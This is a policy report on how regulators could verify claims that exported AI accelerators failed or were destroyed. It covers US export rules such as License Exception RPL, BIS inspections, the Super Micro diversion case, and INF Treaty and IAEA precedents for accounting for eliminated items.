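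Exporters need a license to ship advanced AI chips to many countries, but a license exception lets them ship without one if the shipment meets certain conditions. License Exception RPL covers repairs and replacements. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal rules, publishes its text as section 740.10, *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*.

### The conditions for a replacement

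RPL sets different conditions for parts and whole units. A GPU module inside a server is probably a part, because the definition includes subassemblies, such as a printed circuit board with components mounted on it. That description fits an H100 module fairly well. The definition excludes "major subsystems" made up of several subassemblies. A baseboard with eight GPUs may be one of these, so an exporter who replaced the whole baseboard because of one bad GPU might have to meet the conditions for whole units.

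The exporter may send one new part for each old one, and only for an immediate repair. The server must have been exported lawfully and within the terms of its original authorization. If another company shipped the server, the exporter of the part must first confirm that the shipment was authorized. RPL therefore does not cover replacing a smuggled H100, even if the fault is genuine and the customer returns the old module.

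The exporter also cannot send extra modules for the owner to keep as spares. If the original authorization included spares, the exporter may replace each one as the owner uses it, so the stock does not grow. A verifier who knew how many spares were authorized could ask about any spare H100s above that number.

The new part must not improve the equipment's basic characteristics, such as its capability, performance or productivity. BIS judges this by the performance criteria in its list of controlled goods, according to its 2020 guidance for exporters of chemical equipment. In the guidance's example, a part that raises a pump's flow from 20 to 22 cubic meters an hour is acceptable if the pump's design already allowed for 22, but a part that raises it to 60 is not.

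This test is harder to apply to GPUs. The H200 has about the same computing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. Export controls on AI chips are based mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which measures computing power but not memory. An H200 might pass as a replacement for an H100 under the reasoning in the pump guidance, but it is an improvement under the regulation's broader wording, so an exporter would be unwise to rely on the guidance.

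The conditions for whole units, such as a complete server, are stricter. The exporter can replace a unit that is defective or otherwise unusable but, unlike with parts, not one that has worn out from normal use. For most destinations, the exporter can charge only for transport and labor. For one group of countries that raise national-security concerns, the exporter must also replace the unit within the warranty period or within 12 months of its shipment to the buyer, whichever is shorter. China is in that group but is exempt from this time limit.

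The old part must be destroyed abroad or returned promptly to the company that supplied the new one or to a foreign firm which that company controls. It doesn't have to return to the United States. The regulation doesn't define "promptly" in days, so NVIDIA's ten-day deadline for customers who receive an advance replacement is more specific than the regulation.

Some commercial arrangements would conflict with this condition. A customer abroad might pay NVIDIA's invoice for the new module and keep the failed one, or buy a service that lets it retain failed parts. NVIDIA might accept either arrangement, but if it had shipped the replacement under RPL, the customer would still have to destroy or return the old module.

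### Whether the exception covers AI chips

Section 740.2 restricts the use of license exceptions for advanced AI chips (classified 3A090) and computers that contain them (4A090). In the version of BIS's *Part 740* current in December 2025, the section rules out most exceptions for shipments to three groups of countries, not counting certain US allies. China is in all three groups. The same limits apply to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they operate. RPL is one of the few exceptions still available.

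BIS has since removed several license exceptions through an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The exceptions came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. RPL is much older, and the AI Diffusion Rule did not amend section 740.10, so removing those exceptions probably did not affect RPL. An exporter would still need to check the current wording of section 740.2.

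Other restrictions can block a replacement that meets all of RPL's conditions. RPL does not apply if the original license requires a separate license for any later replacement part. Exporters must also check separate controls on how the buyer will use the chips. The November rule added one for data centers that rent computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. An exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if it knows that the data center provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each.

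Because the original export must have been lawful, the rule excludes most of the restricted chips now in China, including practically all H100s. It is less clear whether it excludes A100s that arrived before the 2022 ban. The text of RPL seems to allow replacing these older chips unless an end-use control forbids the shipment, although Reuters reported that NVIDIA cannot legally replace restricted products in China.

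### One failed module in an exported server

Suppose a US server maker exported an eight-GPU H100 server to a data center in the United Arab Emirates under a BIS license. A year later, one module fails. The server maker approves the return and checks that the license does not forbid replacement under RPL and that no end-use control applies. It then ships one H100 module. The shipping papers carry a standard statement about export controls, and the electronic export filing gives the module's classification, a description and the symbol RPL.

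By using the exception, the server maker certifies that the shipment meets the exception's conditions, including the one about the old module. The server maker can check the serial number and test the chip if the data center returns the old module, but may never see the module again if the data center chooses to have it destroyed.

Under the 2020 guidance, an exporter can confirm that a defective part was destroyed by getting a statement from the end user describing how it "will be disposed of". Sending the part for scrap metal or recycling satisfies the requirement. This is reasonable for a pump impeller, but a recycler who receives an H100 module may repair it, sell it or salvage the chip from the board. Because the statement can describe a planned disposal, the end user could also sign it in good faith while the module is still on a shelf.

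| Who holds it | Likely documents | What they show about the old module |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker | Original license, fault report, approval of the return, export papers for the new module | That it accepted the claim of a fault |
| Server maker, after a return | Receiving record and test results | Identity, if staff read the label; condition, if they test the module |
| Server maker, after destruction abroad | The data center's statement | The owner's account of its disposal |
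| Data center | Diagnostic log, inventory, delivery papers | The owner's own account of the fault |
| Carrier | Delivery record; collection record if the module goes back | That a parcel moved |
| Recycler, if the owner uses one | Receiving record, certificate of destruction | Identity, if staff recorded the serial number first |
| US government | License file and electronic export filing | That the exporter claimed RPL for one new module |

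The US government's records therefore describe the new module better than the failed one. To find out what happened to the failed module, BIS would have to ask the server maker, whose file might contain only the data center's statement. The data center could have signed that statement even if it had sold the module.

### Records of destruction or return

RPL has a stronger record-keeping rule in paragraph (c), but it applies to repairs of other goods, namely equipment that detects explosives or concealed objects, the related software, and "600 series" items, which are mostly military. For each transaction, the exporter must record what it replaced or repaired and where, the type of repair, who received the shipment, the quantity and the country. It must also keep a certification that the old item was destroyed or returned. BIS can ask for these records at any time.

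The classifications for AI chips, 3A090 and 4A090, are not on the list. An exporter that replaces a GPU must still meet the destroy-or-return condition, but paragraph (c) does not require it to keep a certification that it did so. Extending the paragraph to AI chips would fix only part of the problem. The required record does not include a serial number, so an exporter could certify the destruction of one H100 module without identifying which one.

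The general record-keeping rules in BIS's *Part 762* still apply. They cover exports from the United States and known later transfers, and require the people involved to keep the relevant correspondence, contracts, notes and financial records they make or obtain. If the server maker receives a disposal statement by email, it must keep that email. The retention period is five years from the export, any known later transfer or diversion, or the end of the transaction, whichever comes last.

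BIS can ask to inspect these records and can subpoena them from people in the United States. People abroad who must keep records under the regulations must also produce them on request. An investigator could therefore compare the server maker's correspondence with the recycler's certificate, if both still exist and the investigator can obtain the certificate.

But the general rules only require the server maker to keep the records it has. They do not require it to write down the old module's serial number or obtain a photograph of its label. They also exempt some documents that might have helped, including inspection certificates and most warranty certificates. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general list of required records does not include inventory logs, and that the government's export records show cumulative shipments rather than what a site holds today. If a data center received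 1,000 H100s and later 20 replacements, the export records would show 1,020, but the data center should have only 1,000 in service.

BIS has written more exact rules for other goods. Exporters must keep records of the serial number, make, model and caliber of certain firearms. If a foreign owner sends such a firearm to the United States for repair under RPL, the importer gives US customs a list that includes the serial number, and the exporter presents that documentation when the firearm leaves. For certain exports to Libya, the license holder must record the date on which an item was consumed or destroyed in normal use. A rule for GPUs could require records of both the serial number and the date of destruction.

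### The rescinded program for approved data centers

Until November 2026, the regulations also contained a more demanding system for data centers, the Data Center Validated End User program, which would have let approved operators receive AI chips without a separate license for each shipment. BIS created the program in October 2024 and rewrote it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's May 2026 version required operators to report twice a year on their current inventory of the items they had received and the dates they received them.

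The program also required operators to report the quantity and type of chips at each facility every February and August. The report had to include chips lost to failure, damage, relocation and resale. Operators had to keep records for five years, maintain a chain of custody while chips were in transit, and report theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days. Their procedures for disposing of end-of-life chips had to be "verifiable" and ensure that the chips did not enable prohibited activities. BIS did not specify what would make disposal verifiable, such as a witness or a list of serial numbers.

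These duties would have given a verifier far more information than RPL does, but the reports would have come slowly. If a recycler shredded a GPU in early February, just after that month's count, the loss might not have appeared until the inventory report due in mid-July. A recycler that followed the usual 90-day rule could have erased its footage of the shredding about two months before that report was due.

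The program also gave some operators a reason to exaggerate their losses. Operators approved for a single country could install only a limited amount of computing power there, and chips that had failed or been lost did not count toward the cap. For the last quarter of 2026, the cap was about 4.27 billion TPP, or roughly 270,000 H100s. At the overall replacement rate on the Delta supercomputer, an operator at the cap would replace about 1,200 chips a year. If it falsely reported another 1,000 as failed, it could buy 1,000 more while still using the old ones.

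The false claims would bring the apparent failure rate to about 0.8% a year, similar to the rate for Delta's H100s alone. BIS could not detect them from the operator's totals and would need to examine individual chips.

Judging by the published list of approved companies from May 2026, nobody ever had to follow these rules. The list included no data centers, only companies in the older, general program, such as chip-equipment makers with sites in China. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, though the law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the rule remained legally in effect.

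The November 2026 rule ended this uncertainty. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including the program for data centers. The program's inventory and disposal duties were therefore no longer in force in December 2026. Two months before the rescission, Avellar and Grunewald had suggested that BIS extend similar inventory requirements to other chip owners.

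The new rule requires other records instead. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters should obtain and keep evidence of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether companies from China or other restricted countries own or control those customers. This evidence could help BIS find a data center that secretly serves a Chinese company, but it would not show whether a particular H100 had failed.

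The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the US are exempt, but the exemption requires reports, which Katten describes as monthly. Morrison Foerster writes that the company making the shipment or transfer must file these reports, which suggests that the reports cover deliveries rather than the later failure or disposal of installed chips.

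### Licenses for H200s in China

Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell H200s to China case by case instead of presuming denial. The conditions in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) mainly concern supply in the United States, the chips' performance, and who will use them. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay US orders and that total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number sold for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers and have physical security measures.

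An independent US laboratory must also test every shipment before export to confirm the chips' technical capabilities, though it can test a representative sample rather than every chip. The test could be a good time to record serial numbers, since the chips are still in the United States and an independent party is handling them. However, a laboratory that tested 50 H200s from a shipment of 1,000 would have no reason to record the serial numbers of the other 950 unless the license required it.

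BIS's summary of these conditions lists no requirement for inventory logs after delivery, regular reports on failed chips or proof of disposal. Individual licenses are not public and can carry further conditions, so some buyers may still have these duties. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS pressed staff to speed up the approvals. If so, staff may have had less time to negotiate detailed conditions, but this is weak evidence about what any license contains.

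A false report of a failed H200 could also get around the limits on a sale. If the license doesn't forbid it and no other control applies, the exporter could send a replacement under RPL without filing a new application or repeating the certifications that go with one. If the buyer had kept the old chip running, it would then have one more working H200 than BIS had approved.

BIS could prevent this without changing the regulations by making separate approval for replacements a license condition, which would override RPL under the existing rules. It could also require in each license that failed modules be returned to the United States and that someone other than the buyer record their serial numbers before they leave China.

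## The US inspection at issue in the Super Micro prosecution

BIS can send an official to look at exported goods, as well as review an exporter's files or a customer's statement. One of these visits, which BIS calls end-use checks, took place at a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 and now figures in a criminal case about AI servers allegedly smuggled to China. The servers should have worked, so the inspection had a better chance of exposing a fraud than it would have had with chips that the owner had declared failed.

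### How BIS checks an exported item

The International Trade Administration, another agency of the Commerce Department, defines an end-use check as an on-site verification of a party to a transaction. Officials check the buyer as much as the goods, including whether the buyer is a reliable recipient and is complying with the license conditions. BIS can make a pre-license check before it decides on an application, or a post-shipment verification after the goods have left the United States. Only a post-shipment verification can help with a chip that has already been in use.

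According to BIS (2016), a division of its Office of Enforcement Analysis picks the targets by evaluating the end users in exports and license applications. Visual Compliance, a vendor of export-compliance software, writes that analysts also track shipments through the government's electronic export filings.

US officials have no general right to enter a warehouse in another country, so they depend on the host government's cooperation. If that government prevents a check, BIS can put the foreign company on its Unverified List, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Companies on the list face extra licensing requirements and trade restrictions. A listing means that BIS could not confirm the company's legitimacy for reasons outside US control, not that it found diversion. Anyone verifying claims that chips have failed or been destroyed would need a similar category, because a blocked visit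 leaves a chip's status unknown.

Avellar and Grunewald write that inspections could be scheduled or unannounced, but an unannounced visit is difficult if officials in another country have to consent first. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors describe preparations at the warehouse before the Commerce Department's inspection, so somebody there evidently expected it.

At the site, an inspector can compare the equipment with what the exporter shipped. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the serial numbers on a random sample of chips against those reported to BIS. BIS's license and export records give quantities and end users, so the serial numbers may have to come from the exporter or the company under inspection. If the company supplies the list, a match shows only that its labels agree with its own paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald point out that even without serial numbers, an inspector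 may notice that a building could not hold as many chips as the company bought. This check wouldn't work for dead chips, because several hundred broken modules would fit in a storeroom.

After the visit, BIS documents the result, gives the company a final compliance rating and uses the findings in later license decisions. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2026) reported in May that BIS had weaknesses in how it selected high-risk shipments for checks, documented and rated the results, and completed enforcement actions. The audit concerned goods that might reach Russia and Belarus, so it doesn't measure how well BIS checks AI chips. But poor documentation would be a particular problem when a company claims a board has failed, because a later inspector might need to know exactly which board the earlier inspector saw.

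### How many visits BIS can make

In 2024, BIS listed nine positions abroad for export control officers, who carry out end-use checks. Beijing and Frankfurt had two each, and New Delhi, Singapore, Hong Kong, Dubai and Istanbul had one each. Avellar and Grunewald name Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia as places with a high risk of chip diversion, but only Singapore was on the list. BIS can also send special agents from the United States. BIS's *Sentinel Program* (2015) describes teams that visit companies abroad, find out what happened to exported items and meet host-government officials.

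According to Visual Compliance, BIS completed more than 1,000 end-use checks in 50 countries in fiscal year 2018, 55 of them before the goods were exported. The count covers every kind of controlled product and predates the first ban on selling A100s and H100s to China by four years, so it gives only a rough idea of what BIS could do for AI chips now.

The owner of a fleet of 100,000 GPUs might replace about 450 a year. If BIS made a separate visit for each one, that fleet alone would require nearly half as many checks as BIS made worldwide in 2018. Inspectors would instead look at dead chips in batches. If the fleet were spread over ten sites, quarterly inspections would take 40 visits a year. But a chip that failed the day after a visit would stay in the owner's hands for three months before an inspector saw it.

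The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, according to Avellar and Grunewald, who think even that would not fully close the gap between the agency's resources and its work. The request covers the whole agency, including export licensing, so it doesn't show how many inspections the money would fund. Because of this shortage, they want exporters and accredited private auditors to do some of the checking, but no accreditation system for such auditors exists yet.

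### The charges and the defendants' answers

On March 19, 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people associated with Super Micro Computer, the server maker known as Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the charges and states that every fact in them is an allegation.

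Prosecutors allege that the three conspired to send servers containing restricted GPUs to China without a license. A Southeast Asian company, which the Justice Department calls "Company-1", allegedly posed as the final customer. It bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, many assembled in the United States. According to the charges, at least $510 million of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

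Prosecutors also allege that, after the real servers had gone to China, people in the scheme presented non-working replicas with genuine identifiers at inspections by the manufacturer and the Commerce Department. The manufacturer's audit took place in August 2025. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) identifies the Commerce Department's December inspection as a post-shipment verification.

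Supermicro is not a defendant. In March 2026, its chief executive, Charles Liang, described the company as a victim. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an investigation led by the company's independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged smuggling. The company disciplined or dismissed some employees for breaking its policies. It had also received subpoenas from a federal grand jury and the SEC, and the government's inquiries continued after the company's own ended.

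Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty, but Sun changed his plea on October 8, 2026, and admitted four counts of conspiracy, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The counts were for conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that he pleaded under an agreement with prosecutors and expects to be sentenced in September 2027. Chang was still a fugitive when Sun pleaded guilty.

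Liaw maintains that he is not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer argued that Supermicro's response to the grand jury subpoena could contain documents important to the defense, so no jury had heard the evidence as of December 2026. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that a smuggling conspiracy existed, but it does not establish who else took part or confirm every detail of the indictment.

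### What an inspector learns from a label

An inspector who reads a serial number on a server learns only that somebody attached that number to it. Checking serial numbers would catch a company that had an empty warehouse or had mixed up its stock, but it would not show what is inside the case. This is true even if the numbers match the export papers perfectly, since anyone who wanted to deceive the inspector would have made sure they matched.

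A second inspection adds little unless it tests something the first did not. The Justice Department alleges that some of the replicas from the August audit reappeared at the Commerce Department's inspection in December. If both sets of inspectors relied on outward appearance and labels, the second would tend to repeat the first's mistake.

Switching a server on is a much better test. A non-working replica will not start, and a real server without its GPUs will start but will not detect any. In the alleged scheme, the replicas stood in for servers that should have worked, so switching on a single server chosen by the inspector would probably have exposed the fraud. A warehouse test takes some preparation, because an eight-GPU server needs far more power than an ordinary wall socket supplies. The inspector might have to accompany the chosen server to a data center.

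Powering on a server shows that it contains working hardware, but the hardware could be the wrong model. Someone might install cheaper GPUs and alter the software so that it reports H100s. An inspector could guard against this by starting the server from a trusted drive and running a calculation that a slower GPU could not finish within a set time. That would be good evidence of an H100's computing power, but it would not show which H100 it was.

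Attestation can fill that gap, but the inspector still has to make sure the response comes from the chip in the room. A server with a network connection could forward the challenge to the real chip in another country and pass back a valid response. Disconnecting the server from outside networks during the test would remove the easiest way to do this, and the inspector could keep the manufacturer's information for checking the response on a separate device.

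### Why dead chips are harder to inspect

Suppose an owner shows an inspector 450 H100 modules and declares all of them dead. The inspector puts one into a working server and it doesn't start. A dead H100 would do this, but so would a replica or a genuine H100 that somebody had deliberately disabled. A failure to start would count against an owner who had declared the modules working, but here it is consistent with the owner's claim.

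The inspector should still try to get a response from every module, because "dead" may mean only that the owner found the chip too unreliable to keep. The two H100s that Delta's operators replaced may have been in this condition. If such a chip can complete an attestation, the inspector knows which chip it is and can then check whether the fault is real.

If a module gives no response, the inspector can only examine it physically. The inspector can remove the heat sink to check for the GPU package, then compare the board's layout and components with those of a genuine module. This would expose a crude replica, but detecting a better one, with forged markings on its chips, might require a laboratory to X-ray the package or cut it open. Cutting it open gives a clearer answer but leaves less for later inspectors to examine.

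Laboratory work is slow, so inspectors would probably send only a sample. If 45 of the 450 modules were replicas and a laboratory examined 20 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one would be about 88%, assuming the laboratory recognized every replica it saw. If there were only one replica, the chance would be about 4%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defense against large-scale fraud, but it can't show whether a particular unexamined chip is genuine.

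Even a laboratory might miss a swap between two genuine H100s. An owner could buy a broken H100 as scrap, put the label of a working one on it and present it as dead. Because the board, package and die would all be genuine, an examination would correctly conclude that this was a real H100 and that it did not work. The owner's working H100 could still be running somewhere else. To catch this, the examiner would need a way to identify the original H100 without relying on its label, such as a factory record of marks on the package or board.

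### Safeguards that survive a chip's failure

Avellar and Grunewald cite the Super Micro indictment as an example of what inspectors must guard against. They propose checking that equipment works, looking for signs of tampering on its labels and using attestation where a serial-number check is not enough. They also propose safeguards for the people, paperwork and video involved. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective and video inspections as moderately effective at locating exported chips. These ratings may not apply to verifying claims that chips have failed or been destroyed.

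| Safeguard | With a working chip | With a dead chip |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the credentials of the company's representatives | Helps establish who is answering questions | Works equally well |
| Reviewing inventories, rack maps and shipping papers beforehand | Shows what should be present | Works, especially if the records predate the failure |
| Reading a random sample of serial numbers | Shows that the labels are present | Shows the same |
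| Examining labels for tampering | Can reveal a swapped label | Works, and matters more because fewer other tests remain |
| Testing whether the equipment operates | Exposes a non-working replica | Can expose a false claim of failure, but not a replica |
| Attestation | Identifies the chip | Works only if the chip can still respond |
| Photographs with a recorded time and place | Preserve what the inspector saw | Work, and allow comparison with earlier photographs |
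| Live video with unscripted requests | Shows that the video is live | Shows the same, but not whether the chip is genuine |
| Location checks based on response times | Estimate where the chip is | Do not work |
| Return of a named chip at short notice | Puts the chip in the inspector's hands | Works, but leaves its identity to be established |

Avellar and Grunewald want the company to submit the names and credentials of its representatives in advance, and inspectors to verify them on arrival. They include this check because, according to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The check works whatever condition the chips are in. It would also give the verifier a named person to question if a chip presented as dead turned up in working order.

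The choice of inspector matters as much. According to Nonproarchive's account of the indictment, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments to Company-1 on hold and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. An accredited outside auditor would provide some protection against this, provided that neither the owner nor the seller's sales staff could choose the auditor. If an owner claims that chips have failed, it might also propose the repair shop or laboratory that tests them, and the verifier should decline for the same reason.

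Documents also need to come from an independent source. Supermicro completed an internal investigation in 2024, which Gerut says reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls. Court records indicate that the alleged smuggling was under way at the time. Eleven transactions is a small sample, but a larger review of the same kind of paperwork might have reached the same conclusion. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used false documents to show Company-1 as the end user.

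For video inspections, Avellar and Grunewald worry mainly about fake footage, including video generated by AI in real time. They suggest an encrypted connection that the auditor controls and cameras that carry a cryptographic certificate of identity. Each camera should also be in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other. During a walkthrough, the auditor can ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. These measures give good reason to believe the footage is real, but real footage can still show a replica. If a chip is dead, the auditor can't use the footage to confirm that it is genuine.

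Fixed cameras would be more useful for watching dead chips between visits. Avellar and Grunewald describe cameras in tamper-indicating containers, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to monitor nuclear material, and a system that adds laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items. Neither requires the guarded object to be functional. Once an inspector had thoroughly examined a dead H100, the owner could keep it in a watched enclosure. Later inspectors could then check that nobody had opened the enclosure, without examining the chip again. This would not detect a fake that the owner had substituted before the first examination.

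It also would not find working chips at another site. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's focus on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to draw on a broader range of information about each country. A verifier who spent every visit counting dead modules in a declared storeroom could similarly miss working chips elsewhere.

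An inspection would be most useful for checking a later claim that a chip had died if it took place while the chip still worked. The inspector could confirm the chip's identity by attestation, record its serial number and UUID, and take close-up photographs of the board and package, including any scratches or irregularities in the solder. If the owner declared the chip dead a year later, another inspector could compare the board with those photographs. This would make it much harder to pass off a different broken H100 with the right label as the original. But a repair shop could have replaced parts of the board in the meantime, so if the board didn't match the photographs, inspectors would need to check the repair records before anyone accused the owner of fraud.

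## How the INF Treaty verified missiles lost or destroyed

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear missiles. Each had to prove to the other that weapons it once owned no longer existed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed that December, banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), which contains the treaty and a short history, gives the number eliminated as 2,692.

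The INF Treaty had one procedure for missiles that a country destroyed on purpose and another for missiles lost in accidents. Both are relevant to AI accelerators, because a chip usually fails without warning but its owner can choose when to destroy it.

### The declared inventory

Each country first declared its missiles. A memorandum attached to the treaty lists them by base, for example nine SS-20s at the Soviet base at Postavy and 40 Pershing IIs at the American base at Schwäbisch Gmünd in West Germany. The entries give types and quantities but not serial numbers, so the two sides counted missiles rather than tracking individual ones.

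Counting missiles was enough because the treaty banned every missile of the listed types. If Soviet troops had destroyed one SS-20 in place of another, it would have made no difference, since both had to be destroyed. A count would rarely be enough for AI chips, because most H100s would lawfully stay in use. An owner could buy a broken H100 that was never on the verifier's list and destroy it in place of a working one, and a count by model would not reveal the swap.

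The INF Treaty counted the longest stage of a missile in storage as a whole missile. It counted a launch canister the same way unless its owner proved to the other side that it was empty. The treaty had no category for a missile that had stopped working, so a faulty SS-20 stayed on the count until it was destroyed, and inspectors didn't have to judge whether it could be repaired. Similarly strict rules would suit accelerators. A chip regime could count every H100 as usable until its owner proved otherwise.

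The owner could keep missiles only at listed sites or in transit between them, and a transit could last no more than 25 days. Within 48 hours of the end of a transit, the owner had to report its route and times, and at least one location of the missiles for every four days of travel. The owner wrote these reports itself, but the other side could compare them with satellite images and later inspections.

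The declared numbers changed before the eliminations began. The 1987 memorandum lists 859 American and 1,752 Soviet missiles. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), the official history of the US inspection agency, lists 846 and 1,846 to be eliminated. Both countries updated their data when the treaty took effect in June 1988, and inspectors checked the new figures in July and August.

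Lajoie, the agency's first director, describes those weeks in *The INF Treaty*. His teams had 60 days to visit 133 Soviet facilities. Soviet officials at first refused to take an SS-20 out of its canister, saying the missile became unstable outside it. They eventually agreed, and the Americans measured and weighed its two stages with their own instruments. The inspectors therefore knew the dimensions of a real SS-20 before they had to confirm that one was about to be destroyed.

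### Destroying a missile in front of inspectors

A country that planned to destroy missiles had to give at least 30 days' notice of the date, the site, and the number and type of missiles. The United States ran four destruction sites, one of them in West Germany, and the Soviet Union ran eight. According to Harahan, nobody could destroy a missile, launcher or piece of support equipment unless an inspection team was there to record it.

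Under the treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987), an inspector confirmed and recorded the type and number of items immediately before their destruction, and could look inside the canisters. At the first elimination of an SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test site, the canister was open at both ends so that Lajoie's team could measure the missile.

If the owner burned a rocket stage, an inspector had to watch it continuously from this check until the fire was out. The stated purpose of the check was to make sure nobody used the burn to collect test data, but the constant observation also left no time to swap the stage for another.

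The protocol's stated aim was to make restoration impossible, and it specified how much damage was enough. The owner could burn a Pershing II's stages or blow them up, and then had to crush, burn or blow up any motor cases that survived. Crews had to cut American ground-launched cruise missiles in half lengthwise and cut off the wings and tail "at locations that are not assembly joints", because a technician could bolt parts separated at a joint back together. Breaking an H100's die would meet this standard, but desoldering its package from the board would not.

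The protocol let a missile's owner remove and keep the nuclear warhead and guidance elements before the missile reached the site. This did not defeat the treaty's purpose, since the treaty was about missiles. Copying this rule for accelerators would be a mistake, because the owner could keep the most valuable component and the inspector would watch the shredding of a board without it.

Lajoie writes that after an explosion, the inspectors had to return to the spot and make sure nothing was left. A representative of the country that owned the missile and the leader of the inspection team then signed a report of what had been destroyed. In May 1991, an American captain and a Soviet colonel signed the report on the last of 654 SS-20s. A report signed by rival governments is much stronger evidence than a commercial certificate of destruction, which a contractor usually signs for a paying client.

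The owner also had to report the date, place, number and type within 48 hours of the elimination. A missile was removed from the treaty count only after both its destruction and this report.

In the first six months, each side could also destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them. The Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s this way, while the United States decided the method was too costly and complex. Just before each launch, an inspector identified the missile's type by eye. The missile then flew to an impact area, leaving nothing at the launch site to examine, but the inspectors could accept this because they had just seen the missile and watched it leave.

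### When an accident destroyed a missile

These steps are impossible in an accident, because no one can give 30 days' notice or have an inspector waiting, so the protocol had a separate rule for items that were lost or accidentally destroyed. The owner had 48 hours to report the item as eliminated, and had to give its type, its approximate or assumed location, and the circumstances. The other side then had the right to inspect the exact place where the accident happened.

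This inspection was optional, but each side had to inspect planned eliminations. The protocol sets no further procedure for an accident, so the missile seems to have left the count as soon as its owner reported the accident, even if nobody visited the site.

The protocol does not explain why accidents needed their own rule, but the rest of the treaty suggests it was because both countries had to eliminate all the missiles it covered by a fixed date. If destroying a missile in front of inspectors had been the only way to remove it from the count, a country that had lost one at sea or in a fire could never have complied. The short reporting deadline also made it more likely that wreckage would still be there when inspectors arrived, and gave the owner less time to invent a story.

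The rule is weaker for a missile that is lost. An explosion leaves debris and burnt ground, but an inspector who visits the "assumed location" of a missing missile may find nothing. The deadline is also hard to meet, because it runs from the loss itself, which the owner may not notice for days.

Harahan mentions no use of the accident rule in his account of the eliminations, and no other use of it is well known. The rule may never have been tested by a disputed claim, so it is better evidence of what two rivals were willing to accept in a treaty than of what would detect cheating.

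Each country could also keep up to 15 missiles on public display, after removing the propellant.

| How a missile left the count | Notice to the other side | Inspection | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning, explosion or cutting | At least 30 days before | Required | Crushed or cut pieces |
| Launch | At least 10 days before | Required | Nothing at the launch site |
| Accident or loss | Within 48 hours after | Optional, at the place of the accident | Whatever the accident left, if anyone could find it |
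| Static display | Location of the display | Optional, within 60 days of the notice | The disabled missile |

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the same two countries signed in 1991 to limit long-range nuclear weapons, covered a case closer to that of a failed chip. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis* of START, its rules for removing items from the count applied to "disablement beyond repair" as well as accidental loss. The owner had to describe how the item had become disabled. A chip regime with a similar category would have to settle who decides that a chip is beyond repair, since shops in Shenzhen already repair accelerators that NVIDIA will not.

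### How the IAEA accounts for lost nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it has long dealt with claims that some of it is gone. Under INFCIRC/153, the model agreement the agency published in 1972, a country must send a special report without delay if it believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount of material.

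The threshold exists partly because much nuclear material is powder or liquid. Some sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error, so the recorded and measured amounts rarely match exactly. Accelerators are separate objects, so a missing H100 is never a measurement error. A verifier might still want a threshold to decide which losses to investigate first, since honest owners also lose track of equipment, as Morgan Stanley did.

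Material leaves the IAEA's safeguards under this agreement when the agency determines that it has been used up, is too diluted for any relevant nuclear use, or cannot practicably be recovered. This is a better model for accelerators than the INF accident rule because the verifier decides rather than the owner, and because the test is whether anyone could recover the material, not whether it is useful in its present state. Under such a rule, an H100 with a burnt-out power circuit but a sound die would still be tracked, whereas one with a shredded die could be removed from the inventory.

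### Why the treaty's methods only partly fit accelerators

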